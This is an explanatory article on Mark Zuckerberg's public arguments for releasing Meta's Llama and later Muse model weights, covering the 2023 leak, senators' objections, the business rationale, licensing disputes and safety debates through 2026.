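# Mark Zuckerberg's Public Case for Open-Weight AI, 2023–2024

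## From a restricted release to Llama 3.1: the leak, the senators' letter and the decision to open up

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that generate text, which Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released between February 2023 and April 2025. Meta's main rivals in AI, OpenAI and Google, kept their best models on their own servers and gave users access through chatbots and paid services. From July 2023, Meta let anybody who accepted its licence download a Llama model and run it without Meta's involvement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, defended this policy in interviews, on earnings calls, before senators and, in July 2024, in an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that giving the models away was good for Meta's business and also made AI safer. Meta had originally intended the first model only for approved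 researchers, but it leaked within a week.

### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A language model predicts how a text continues, one word or piece of a word (a "token") at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. Training is the expensive part. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the research paper on Meta's first model, reports that training the largest version, which has 65 billion parameters, took about 21 days on 2,048 high-end graphics chips. The trained weights are stored in files that are easy to copy.

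With a closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, the maker keeps the model's files to itself. People use the model through a website or a paid software interface, and the company can log their requests, ban them or replace the model with a corrected version overnight. Anyone may download the files of an open-weight model, but its maker can still keep the training data private and attach conditions to use. For that reason, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, disputes Zuckerberg's description of Llama as open source.

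Anyone who has the weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. In a single short experiment, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model on examples of instructions, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. Fine-tuning also turns a raw model into a chatbot. A raw model only continues text, so a user who wants to know about relativity does better to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" than to ask a question.

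A person with a private copy of a model can remove its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Further fine-tuning can undo the safety training, which is encoded in the weights, and the filters run alongside the model, so the person can leave them out. Nover's *Why Meta opened up* quotes President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which lists "the removal of safeguards within the model" among the security risks of publishing weights.

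### Galactica and the first LLaMA

Meta had a recent reason to be careful in early 2023. In November 2022 it had put online a demo of Galactica, a language model for science whose training data included 48 million scientific papers. Galactica cited papers that did not exist, and users got it to write about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demo down on 17 November after three days of outcry, VentureBeat recounted a year later. The model's code stayed available to anyone, The Conversation noted at the time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. It also made things up, and it became one of the fastest-growing services ever.

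Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had "probably misjudged" expectations. People had treated a research project as a product. "If I was to do it today, we would just manage the release," she said.

Meta announced LLaMA, a restricted release, on 24 February 2023 in four sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Its selling point was efficiency. The 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single graphics chip, yet Touvron and colleagues found that it beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Researchers without a data centre could therefore study a good model directly. Zuckerberg wrote on Instagram that "Meta is committed to this open model of research" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

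Meta at first offered LLaMA only to approved applicants. According to its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The stated purpose was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter when asked why researchers had to fill in a form. He said that the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". The announcement was about harm that users might do to others, while LeCun was talking about harm to Meta's reputation. A form gives Meta's reputation some protection, since the company can say that it took care. It does much less to prevent misuse, because a single careless or defiant applicant is enough to defeat it.

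### The leak

On 3 March 2023, seven days after the announcement, somebody posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a torrent, a download in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. The date comes from Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Later accounts are less precise about the interval. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023) says the full model was online "within days", while Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, says "within weeks".

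A developer who goes by shawwn described what happened next in an interview three days after the leak. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files he had already downloaded. One contained a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker, and he used it to get the model directly from Meta's servers in about half an hour. He told everyone, and Meta shut the link off within two hours, at around two in the morning. Ninety minutes later, he had put a full copy on a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads and pointed his download script to it. He did not think the leaker worked at Meta, because the company sent links of this kind to approved outside applicants. This is an inference, but the link in the torrent supports it.

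He also found out why early users had been calling the model useless. Meta's sample code had poor default settings, with nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. He changed a few of them and judged the output close to GPT-3's. Within days of the leak, an outsider had improved on Meta's own setup, the sort of free help that advocates of openness promise.

Meta neither denied the leak nor changed its approach. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a spokesperson who conceded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the company still believed its strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta would not give up open research either. Meanwhile, its agents were sending takedown requests, including a copyright notice to the code-hosting site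 GitHub on 20 March against shawwn's download script (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to the original and all its copies, 403 repositories in total, but this could not remove weights that people had already downloaded.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later compared the attempt to contain the model to Swiss cheese. LeCun told Goldman that Meta's leaders were more surprised by how many people wanted the model. Developers and researchers wrote to LeCun, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth and Zuckerberg, asking the company to release it properly.

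### The letter from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent Zuckerberg a five-page letter complaining about the leak (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which had heard testimony from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, three weeks earlier.

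The letter is less hostile to openness than its reputation suggests. Blumenthal and Hawley granted that outsiders with access to a full model can find vulnerabilities and help fix them, and that closed systems such as GPT-4 do not allow the same research and testing. They also worried that keeping expertise in a few companies could stifle competition and entrench the incumbents, and wrote that open models can help prevent this. Zuckerberg made much the same points the following year.

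The senators acknowledged that ChatGPT had also helped people to write malware and phishing messages. But they argued that, "at least at this stage of technology's development", the operator of a centralised model can update it and respond to abuse, whereas a model whose weights are public "will always be available to bad actors". This argument holds even if LLaMA was not especially dangerous, because it rests only on the premise that nobody can recall published weights, which Meta's own takedown campaign had just illustrated.

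As evidence, the senators cited a request, put to both ChatGPT and LLaMA, to "write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money". ChatGPT refused on ethical grounds, and LLaMA wrote the note. The senators added that LLaMA also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism, and that people had already used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The comparison is accurate, but it is between a finished product and a raw model. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, while Meta had given LLaMA no comparable training, so it would continue nearly any text. That supports the senators' complaint that Meta had done little to restrict the model. It is weaker evidence against open weights as such, because a company can train a model to refuse such requests before publishing it, even if users can later remove the refusals.

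The senators' most serious charge was that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release, although a leak was foreseeable. The public record supports much of this charge. Touvron and colleagues tested the model for toxic language (on about 100,000 prompts), stereotypes, gender bias in interpreting pronouns, and truthfulness, and wrote that these tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". None of the tests covered how useful the model would be to a fraudster or a hacker, or what would follow if the weights leaked. But the senators went too far in writing that Meta seemed not even to have considered the ethics of public release, since Meta had restricted access and cited misuse as its reason.

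They closed with nine questions and a deadline of 15 June. Several concerned the leak itself:

- what Meta had done beforehand to assess the risk that the model would spread, and whom it had consulted;
- how many researchers it had approved, and by what criteria;
- what it had done since to track and limit misuse.

The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers instead of sending them the weights, and whether it had any policy on when a model is too capable to publish. Another question was whether the training data included posts by Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp users.

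If Meta replied, its answer does not appear to be public. There also seems to be no record of a second letter from senators to Zuckerberg about Llama's weights, though that is harder to rule out. Hawley signed another letter to Meta in August 2025, with Brian Schatz, Katie Britt and others, but it was about the company's chatbots (Chalfant, 2025, *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*).

People who built or studied open models saw the letter of June 2023 as a warning. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told VentureBeat that it was a "nasty gram". He said it didn't threaten regulation but implied an "or else", and that similar pressure could spread to any company that hosted open models. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a political scientist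 at Berkeley, suspected that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, feared open competitors, as it had once feared the free operating system Linux. Neither Falcon nor Weber offered evidence of coordination.

The objections to the letter's substance were better. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped to create a widely used anti-spam system and whose company Together was building an open replica of LLaMA's training data, said that spammers have far cheaper tools than language models. That is a fair answer on bulk spam, but not on the senators' own example, a personal note in the voice of a relative. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, admitted that people could misuse LLaMA for spam and disinformation. He still thought the risk acceptable because the models were smaller and weaker than the best closed ones, though Meta intended to close that gap. A laboratory backed by the government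 of the United Arab Emirates had by then published a better model with 40 billion parameters, so holding LLaMA back would have changed little. Manning preferred to regulate uses of the technology rather than its availability.

### Zuckerberg decides

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter. That week he told Meta's staff that the company remained committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI. A week later VentureBeat, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that Meta was preparing the next version of LLaMA for commercial use.

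Meta's leaders were still divided, and they argued the question in weekly calls. According to Goldman's account, which draws on interviews with several of the people involved, LeCun and Pineau favored a wide release. They thought outside developers would improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone, and Meta was visibly behind in the race that ChatGPT had started. Executives whom Goldman does not name opposed them. They worried that customers who got used to a free product would be hard to charge later, and they worried about the legal consequences for Meta if somebody used the model for a hacking spree. Meta had already been publicly rebuked over both Galactica and the first LLaMA.

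Nover also describes a debate in which LeCun favoured openness and the legal team warned that it would draw regulators' attention, but places it before the February 2023 release. There may have been two rounds of debate. But Meta required people to apply for access to the first LLaMA, which makes it unlikely that LeCun had won by then, so Goldman's dating fits the events better.

Zuckerberg listened to "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle", according to Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI. Zuckerberg then made the decision himself, and LeCun remembers him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

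On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 free for research and nearly all commercial use. It came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a raw model and as a version fine-tuned for conversation. Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook, "I believe it would unlock more progress if the ecosystem were more open."

The release met some of the senators' complaints. Meta had trained the chat versions to be safe as well as helpful, using people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* that outside testers had tried to provoke harmful behaviour and that a use policy forbade crime and warfare. But the senators' central question was how Meta would keep its weights from spreading, and Meta was now distributing them deliberately. The same download offer included the raw versions, which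 lacked the chat models' safety training.

### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

Two more releases in 2024 extended the policy from mid-sized models to one that Meta described as frontier-level. The sizes below match those in the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). "Context" is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

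| Model | Release | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Context (tokens) | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | 1 to 1.4 trillion | 2,048 | Approved researchers, for non-commercial work |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | 2 trillion | 4,096 | Anyone accepting the licence, most businesses included |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8, 70 | 15 trillion | 8,192 | As for Llama 2 |
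| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | 15 trillion | 128,000 | As for Llama 2 |

Llama 3 improved through more training text rather than greater size. Zuckerberg said that its 8-billion-parameter version was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, which was almost nine times bigger. Llama 3.1 also increased the size, and its 405-billion-parameter version matched or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks, Goldman reported. Manning's argument that Meta's models were too weak to worry about therefore no longer applied.

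Few people could run the new model at home. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 810 gigabytes, roughly ten times the memory of one of the chips Meta used to train the first LLaMA. Companies with the hardware offered access instead, including the data firm Databricks, which made the Llama 3.1 models available on its platform that same month.

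## Why Zuckerberg said giving models away would serve Meta

Meta's shareholders were paying for these models, and some wanted to know what the company gained by giving them away. Zuckerberg answered in his opening remarks on the quarterly investor call of 1 February 2024, between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The transcript, Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), contains the most orderly version of his commercial argument.

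### The case he put to investors

Zuckerberg started from Meta's existing practice of publishing its general software infrastructure and keeping its products' code private. He counted Llama as infrastructure, like PyTorch, the toolkit for building AI models that Meta had developed and given away years earlier. Instagram and Meta AI, the company's assistant, were products.

Zuckerberg said publishing its AI infrastructure would benefit Meta in several ways. Outsiders who used and examined the models would find faults and cheaper ways to run them, and Meta could adopt the improvements. Lower running costs mattered because Meta expected to own computing power equivalent to about 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then the usual chip for this work, by the end of 2024. If enough companies built on Llama, it might also become the industry standard, and new inventions from elsewhere would then fit Meta's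 systems with little adaptation. He also said openness helped Meta hire, because researchers like to work on systems that other people will use.

He thought Meta gave up little by releasing Llama. A rival could copy the model but not Meta's data or its apps, which more than 3 billion people used every day, and turning a model into a product takes a lot of work. He expected other companies to publish models anyway, so keeping Llama secret would deprive others of little. Meta did earn nearly all its revenue from advertising, $38.7 billion of $40.1 billion in the quarter he was reporting, whereas OpenAI charged for its models and would have been giving away its product.

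Some of these benefits are much easier to get than others. A model only has to be popular to attract bug reports and job applicants. To be the standard, it has to stay close enough to the best models that other companies keep choosing it, and Meta would have to keep paying for that.

### The $10 billion model

In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview released alongside Llama 3 in April 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Meta would still publish a future model if it cost $10 billion to develop and was totally safe. Zuckerberg answered, "As long as it's helping us then yeah."

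Zuckerberg cited the Open Compute Project as a precedent. Through it, Meta had published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. Other companies adopted the designs, so manufacturers organised their supply chains around them. Higher volumes lowered prices, which saved Meta billions of dollars on equipment. He hoped that opening its models would bring similar savings. He said Meta would spend "tens, or a hundred billion dollars or more over time" on AI, and if outsiders worked out how to run the models 10% more efficiently, Meta would save billions or tens of billions.

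A 10% saving on $100 billion of spending is $10 billion, the price of Patel's hypothetical model. The saving is $3 billion if spending is $30 billion.

The saving would reach $10 billion only if the improvement applied to all $100 billion of spending, but Meta also uses its chips to train new models and to select what people see on Facebook and Instagram. If only half the money went on running Llama, the saving would be $5 billion. Some of that improvement might also have happened if Meta had kept the model private. If its own engineers would have found half of it, the saving from releasing the model would fall to $2.5 billion. Meta also has to pay for the model up front, while the savings arrive over years.

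The comparison is too hard on Zuckerberg in another respect. Meta wanted the model for its own products, so it would have spent the $10 billion whether or not it published the result. The savings therefore need to exceed only what Meta loses by publishing, not the cost of training. That loss is the money it could have made by selling access, plus any lead over its rivals it could have kept through secrecy. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole described much the same test in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), where they argued that a company should give software away when the extra profit on the products that go with it exceeds the profit from selling it. In early 2024 Meta was selling almost no access to models and had no lead to protect, so even $2.5 billion would have been a good return.

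On the February call, Zuckerberg acknowledged that lower computing costs "benefit everyone including us". Meta buys so much computing that a lower bill is worth having even if it gives the company no advantage over Google and Microsoft, which can also run their models more cheaply if they adopt the same techniques.

He also told Patel that the argument would no longer hold if the model ended up being "more of the product itself". Publishing it would then be "a trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity that anyone can offer cheaply. He didn't think this had happened yet.

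Many investors thought Meta would give its models away only for a while before making its technology proprietary. Zuckerberg said they couldn't "wrap their head around" the policy. He compared them to Romans before the emperor Augustus, and said those Romans understood peace only as the short rest before an enemy's next attack.

### Linux, Apple and the developers

"Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg's essay of July 2024, repeated most of this for a wider public and opened with a historical comparison. In the early days of high-performance computing, the big technology companies each developed a closed version of the Unix operating system. Linux, which anyone could use and modify, came later. It was cheaper at first, and it later became more advanced and more secure as well because so many people worked on it. It now runs most of the world's cloud servers and, inside Android,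 most of its phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in the same way.

Zuckerberg used the comparison with Unix to explain why Meta could not just build a good model and keep it to itself. Llama needed tools made by others, chips tuned to run it, and services built around it. If Meta were its only user, he wrote, none of these would develop, and Llama would fare no better than the closed versions of Unix had.

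Zuckerberg listed what developers had told him they wanted. They wanted to fine-tune models on their own data and distil them, using a large model's output to train a smaller one that suits the job. They did not want to depend on a supplier that could change a model, raise its price or withdraw it. Many had data too sensitive to send to another company. They also wanted low costs, and he claimed that running the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much as using a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wanted to invest in whatever would be the long-term standard.

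Meta's apps reach people mostly through phones whose software Apple and Google control, and Zuckerberg did not want a handful of AI companies to have the same power over him. In the essay, he complained of Apple's fees, its arbitrary rules and the features it had kept Meta from launching. He called this "a major reason" for his belief in open systems, a phrase Entrepreneur used in its headline, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI*. He had earlier told Patel that Apple took "a bunch of your money", but that being told "nope, you're not launching that" upset him more.

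Independence from OpenAI and Google is a strong reason for Meta to own a model but a weaker reason to publish one, since a private model would also provide it. To justify publishing, Zuckerberg needs the claim that a private model would fall behind a shared one, so much of his argument depends on the comparison with Linux.

### The licence and the dispute over "open source"

Llama's terms were very different from Linux's. The Llama 2 licence let people use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. A use policy prohibited certain purposes. Until Llama 3.1, the licence also forbade using the model's output to improve any language model outside the Llama family, which ruled out much of the distillation that the essay said developers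 wanted.

Zuckerberg told Patel that the 700-million clause was meant to get Meta part of the revenue if a company like Microsoft or Amazon resold Llama through its cloud service. He wanted such companies to "just come talk to us before you go do that". By then, Meta had deals with nearly all the big cloud companies. Zuckerberg did not know how significant the income would be, and said it wasn't the main point.

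The clause fits this explanation only loosely, because it applies to companies based on how many users they have, not whether they resell the model. A smaller host such as Databricks can charge for access to Llama without asking Meta, while ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, needs permission even to use the model only in its own app. Whether or not Meta intended it, the clause also let the company refuse Llama to its largest competitors.

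Entrepreneur noted that the Open Source Initiative objected within days of Llama 2's release because Meta restricts how people can use the model. The Initiative's definition of open source forbids discriminating against any person or group, as the 700-million clause does, or against any field of activity, as the use policy does. Zuckerberg told Patel that it was in many ways "a very permissive open source license", apart from the limit on the largest companies, but that limit is enough to disqualify the license under the Initiative's definition.

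The quarrel over the name damages the comparison with Linux, though it may seem pedantic to most developers, who will never have 700 million users. Competitors all contribute to Linux because its licence gives them the same rights and no owner can take those rights away. Their improvements also go into the next version. But a fine-tuned Llama is a separate copy whose changes do not go into Meta's next model, and outsiders cannot make that next model themselves without Meta's training data and a huge budget. If Meta stopped publishing weights, developers would keep the old ones but have to look elsewhere for new ones. They would be better off than the customers of a closed supplier that shut down, but they would not have the long-term standard that Zuckerberg had offered them.

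The comparison does hold for the software around the model. A programmer wrote llama.cpp in March 2023 to run the first LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, and volunteers have been making it faster since. In October 2026 Meta still listed llama.cpp among the programs that could run its newest open-weight model. This is the kind of free help Zuckerberg had predicted, although llama.cpp runs other companies' models just as well.

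### Llama 4 and two forecasts

Zuckerberg made two testable forecasts in the essay. He expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, and he believed that Llama 3.1 would mark the point when most developers began to use mainly open models.

The first forecast was wrong. Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025 in two versions, Scout and Maverick. Meta advertised Maverick's second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. But Meta had entered a special version tuned for conversation. When the site tested the version people could download, it came 32nd. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, and finished training it, but postponed the launch because of poor internal results, CEO Insights Asia (2025) reported. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) said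 that Llama "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley" and that the family seemed to be heading for retirement. On the February 2024 call, Zuckerberg had talked about research for Llama 5, 6 and 7.

In another interview with Patel, at the end of April 2025, Zuckerberg said that open models were generally on track to overtake closed ones in use that year. By the available counts, they did not. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that the open share of companies' language model use had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year, and blamed the fall partly on Llama's stagnation. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models, found that open models made up about a third of its own traffic by late 2025, with much of the growth coming from Chinese models. Its data exclude models that companies run on their own machines, so the true share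 may be higher. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes an American market "increasingly dominated" by companies with closed models, which is consistent with Menlo's estimate but is a reporter's judgement rather than a measurement.

Zuckerberg was closer to right about open models in general than about Meta's. Nolan reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had come uncomfortably close to the best American systems with models that anyone can download. Open development did produce a rival to closed AI, as the history of Linux would suggest, but it came from companies other than Meta.

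### The turn to closed models

In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a new research team, called it Meta Superintelligence Labs and, according to The Star, began to favour proprietary models it could charge for. This complicates the argument about recruitment, since Meta was now hiring people to build models it might not share.

Zuckerberg signalled the change on 30 July 2025 in a memo on what he called personal superintelligence. Citing safety, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). When analysts asked him about it on that day's earnings call, he denied that his thinking had "particularly changed", saying Meta had never published everything, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* But he also said that some models were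 getting too big for most people to run, and that sharing those might mainly help competitors. This was a new argument; a year earlier he had published a model that needed about 810 gigabytes of memory and said that doing so gave away no great advantage.

The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. It ran Meta's own assistant, and outsiders could reach it only through a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) therefore called it "even more proprietary" than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Fortune's report and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) both date from the launch on 8 April 2026. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* instead puts the debut in July and describes a model that people pay to use. The two launch-day reports are better evidence. The July date may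 belong to Muse Spark 1.1, a later version that Meta introduced with a paid interface for developers.

By mid-2026 Meta was selling access to its models, and the exception Zuckerberg had described to Patel now applied. The investors he had compared to Romans had guessed right about Meta's best model, at least for a while.

The potential saving from outside help had meanwhile grown. Meta expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to the advertising trade publication PPC Land, so a 10% saving would be worth at least $13 billion. That spending also gave Meta a reason to look for new revenue. It had $784 million in cash left over after its investments in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $11.5 billion in the last quarter of 2023.

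### The August 2026 essay and the partial return

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published another long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that the choice was between superintelligence "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" and a tool for everybody, and that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralisation than about any specific risk others were discussing.

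The business case had almost disappeared from the essay. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", and the name Llama did not appear. In 2024 Zuckerberg had explained to shareholders how openness would cut Meta's costs. Now he was mostly addressing Washington, arguing that America needed the world's best open models and that the government should remove the obstacles to building them. Nolan suspected that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to have a political argument for public support. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, the industry analyst Nick Patience (2026) saw a more ordinary business motive, getting Meta's AI onto computers that Meta does not make.

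Meta released a model, Muse Glimmer, with the essay. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that the model has 30 billion parameters and that Meta's engineers compressed it from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, small enough for a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta distilled it from the closed Muse Spark. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open source licence with no limit on users and no list of forbidden purposes, so the old complaint about Llama's terms does not apply.

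Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a much larger model that it had launched in closed form five days before, and did so on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion per token, and *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) confirms that this is the promised version. The model can run on two linked top-end Apple desktop computers. Meta again used its own licence, with "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, though not all, pay nothing.

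| Model | Launch | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 5 April 2025 | Yes, from launch |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced 5 April 2025, then postponed | No |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | From 15 October 2026, as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Yes, from launch |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | No |

Meta released Muse Wonder three days before the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta said the open model was the weaker of the two, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which it could hardly have done if Muse Wonder had been open too.

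Meta had thus kept Muse Spark 1.2 to itself for ten weeks and published it once it had something better to sell. In a passage of the August essay on competition with foreign laboratories, quoted by PPC Land, Zuckerberg wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". In July 2024 he had argued that publishing a model gives away no massive advantage, because the next best is always close behind. The two claims can both be true if a model's lead is valuable when it is new but soon shrinks, and Meta has acted as if this were so since August 2026.

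## Why Zuckerberg said open models would be safer

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had complained that nobody can take a published model back from the people who misuse it. Cheaper computing did not address that complaint, and Zuckerberg answered it by arguing that openness makes AI safer. He made this argument four times between June 2023 and July 2024, and his reasons and conditions changed over that time.

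### 2023: too weak to worry about

In the week of the senators' letter, the podcaster Lex Fridman released an interview with Zuckerberg, *Future of AI at Meta, Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp* (2023). When Fridman asked about putting a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors, Zuckerberg replied mainly that LLaMA was not very powerful. He understood the biggest models from OpenAI and Google to be about ten times its size, and he said nobody would mistake LLaMA for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities.

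Zuckerberg also said that open source programs tend to be more secure than programs written in secret, because more people look for flaws in them. He expected outside scrutiny to help in the same way with alignment, the work of getting a model to do what people intend. Researchers had already tried many ways of fine-tuning LLaMA to be safer, and Meta was learning from them.

The argument that models are too weak to be dangerous will stop applying as they improve, leaving only the argument that scrutiny makes open models safer, if that is right. Zuckerberg told Fridman there was a good chance that openness would still be right near superintelligence, but that he had "certainly" not decided.

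Late in the interview, Fridman raised the fear, associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. Zuckerberg said he had thought about it a lot because serious people were worried. He had concluded that current models were far from that danger, and he feared that focusing on remote catastrophes would distract companies from fraud and scams, which he considered almost certain to come.

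Zuckerberg then distinguished intelligence from autonomy. He described the neocortex as the thinking part of the brain, which serves older, simpler parts that supply the impulses, and suggested that a very intelligent machine might likewise remain a tool. A virus, by contrast, has hardly any intelligence but spreads by itself and does great harm. He therefore wanted policymakers to focus on autonomy and work out how to govern it before anyone built systems that make many decisions on their own.

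This distinction is sensible, but it fits badly with publishing weights, because whoever holds a model's weights decides how much autonomy to give it. A short program can let the model run commands, read the results and carry on, and Meta cannot intervene. LLaMA was too weak in 2023 for that to matter much, but Meta built Muse Spark Open for "agentic work", in which a model carries out long tasks by itself.

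On 13 September 2023 Zuckerberg spoke at an AI forum that Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues convened. According to the prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), he said Meta were "not zealots" about openness and that closed models were good too. He gave four reasons for Meta's approach. First, he argued that it was better for the world's technical standard to come from an American company than from Abu Dhabi, where the next-best open model was made. Second, Meta could build safeguards into its models, and cloud companies could add filters to the versions "most people will actually use". Third, outside scrutiny made software safer. Fourth, open models gave more people and businesses access to the technology.

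By referring only to most people, Zuckerberg conceded that some would use versions without the filters, and the senators' letter was about those users. He also repeated that if AI systems came close to superintelligence, the balance of considerations would shift and Meta would reconsider.

### Patel asks for a threshold

A model that is good enough at one harmful thing can be dangerous to publish long before it approaches superintelligence. Zuckerberg allowed for this in April 2024, when he told Patel that Meta had not committed to publishing everything. He said that if a model's capabilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt it was "not responsible" to publish it, "then we won't".

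Patel asked what specific change in Llama 4 or Llama 5 would make Zuckerberg hesitate. Zuckerberg said that was hard to answer in the abstract, and he did not give a threshold. Any product can behave badly, and he thought this acceptable as long as its maker could mitigate the harm, so the question was which harms Meta could not mitigate. Meta had identified 18 or 19 categories of harmful behaviour on its social networks and built AI systems to detect them. He expected to develop a similar taxonomy for models over time, an idea Patel liked.

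Meta can delete a post on Facebook, but, as Patel pointed out next, it does not run other people's copies of Llama. If Meta makes a model safer by fine-tuning it, anyone with the weights can undo that. Patel thought current models were no worse than a Google search, but a later one might look at a user's petri dish, explain why the smallpox sample had not grown and tell them what to change. He asked how Meta would mitigate that.

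Zuckerberg acknowledged that while most people would use an open model as released, some acting in bad faith would try to strip out its protections. He called this an issue but offered no way to stop them. Instead, he said that AI concentrated in a few hands might be as dangerous as AI that everyone has.

Zuckerberg imagined someone travelling back a year or two in time with a list of all the security holes found since, which would let them break into almost any system. A sufficiently intelligent AI, he argued, might find the same holes unaided and give its owner the same advantage. He said society has dealt with such flaws partly through open source software, because fixes spread to banks, hospitals and governments instead of staying inside one company's products. An AI system doing something bad worried him less than an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than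 everyone else.

Patel found this plausible but asked how the existence of open models would stop somebody with a bioweapon, and whether the rest of the world would just develop vaccines very fast. Zuckerberg returned to the example of hacking, where he said a weaker AI will succeed less often against a system that a stronger AI protects. Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons didn't work like that.

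"I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg answered. He said it made sense to worry about biological weapons in particular, and that Meta could try to leave certain knowledge out of a model's training. But he said a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk if nobody else had an AI able to recognise and counter the threat.

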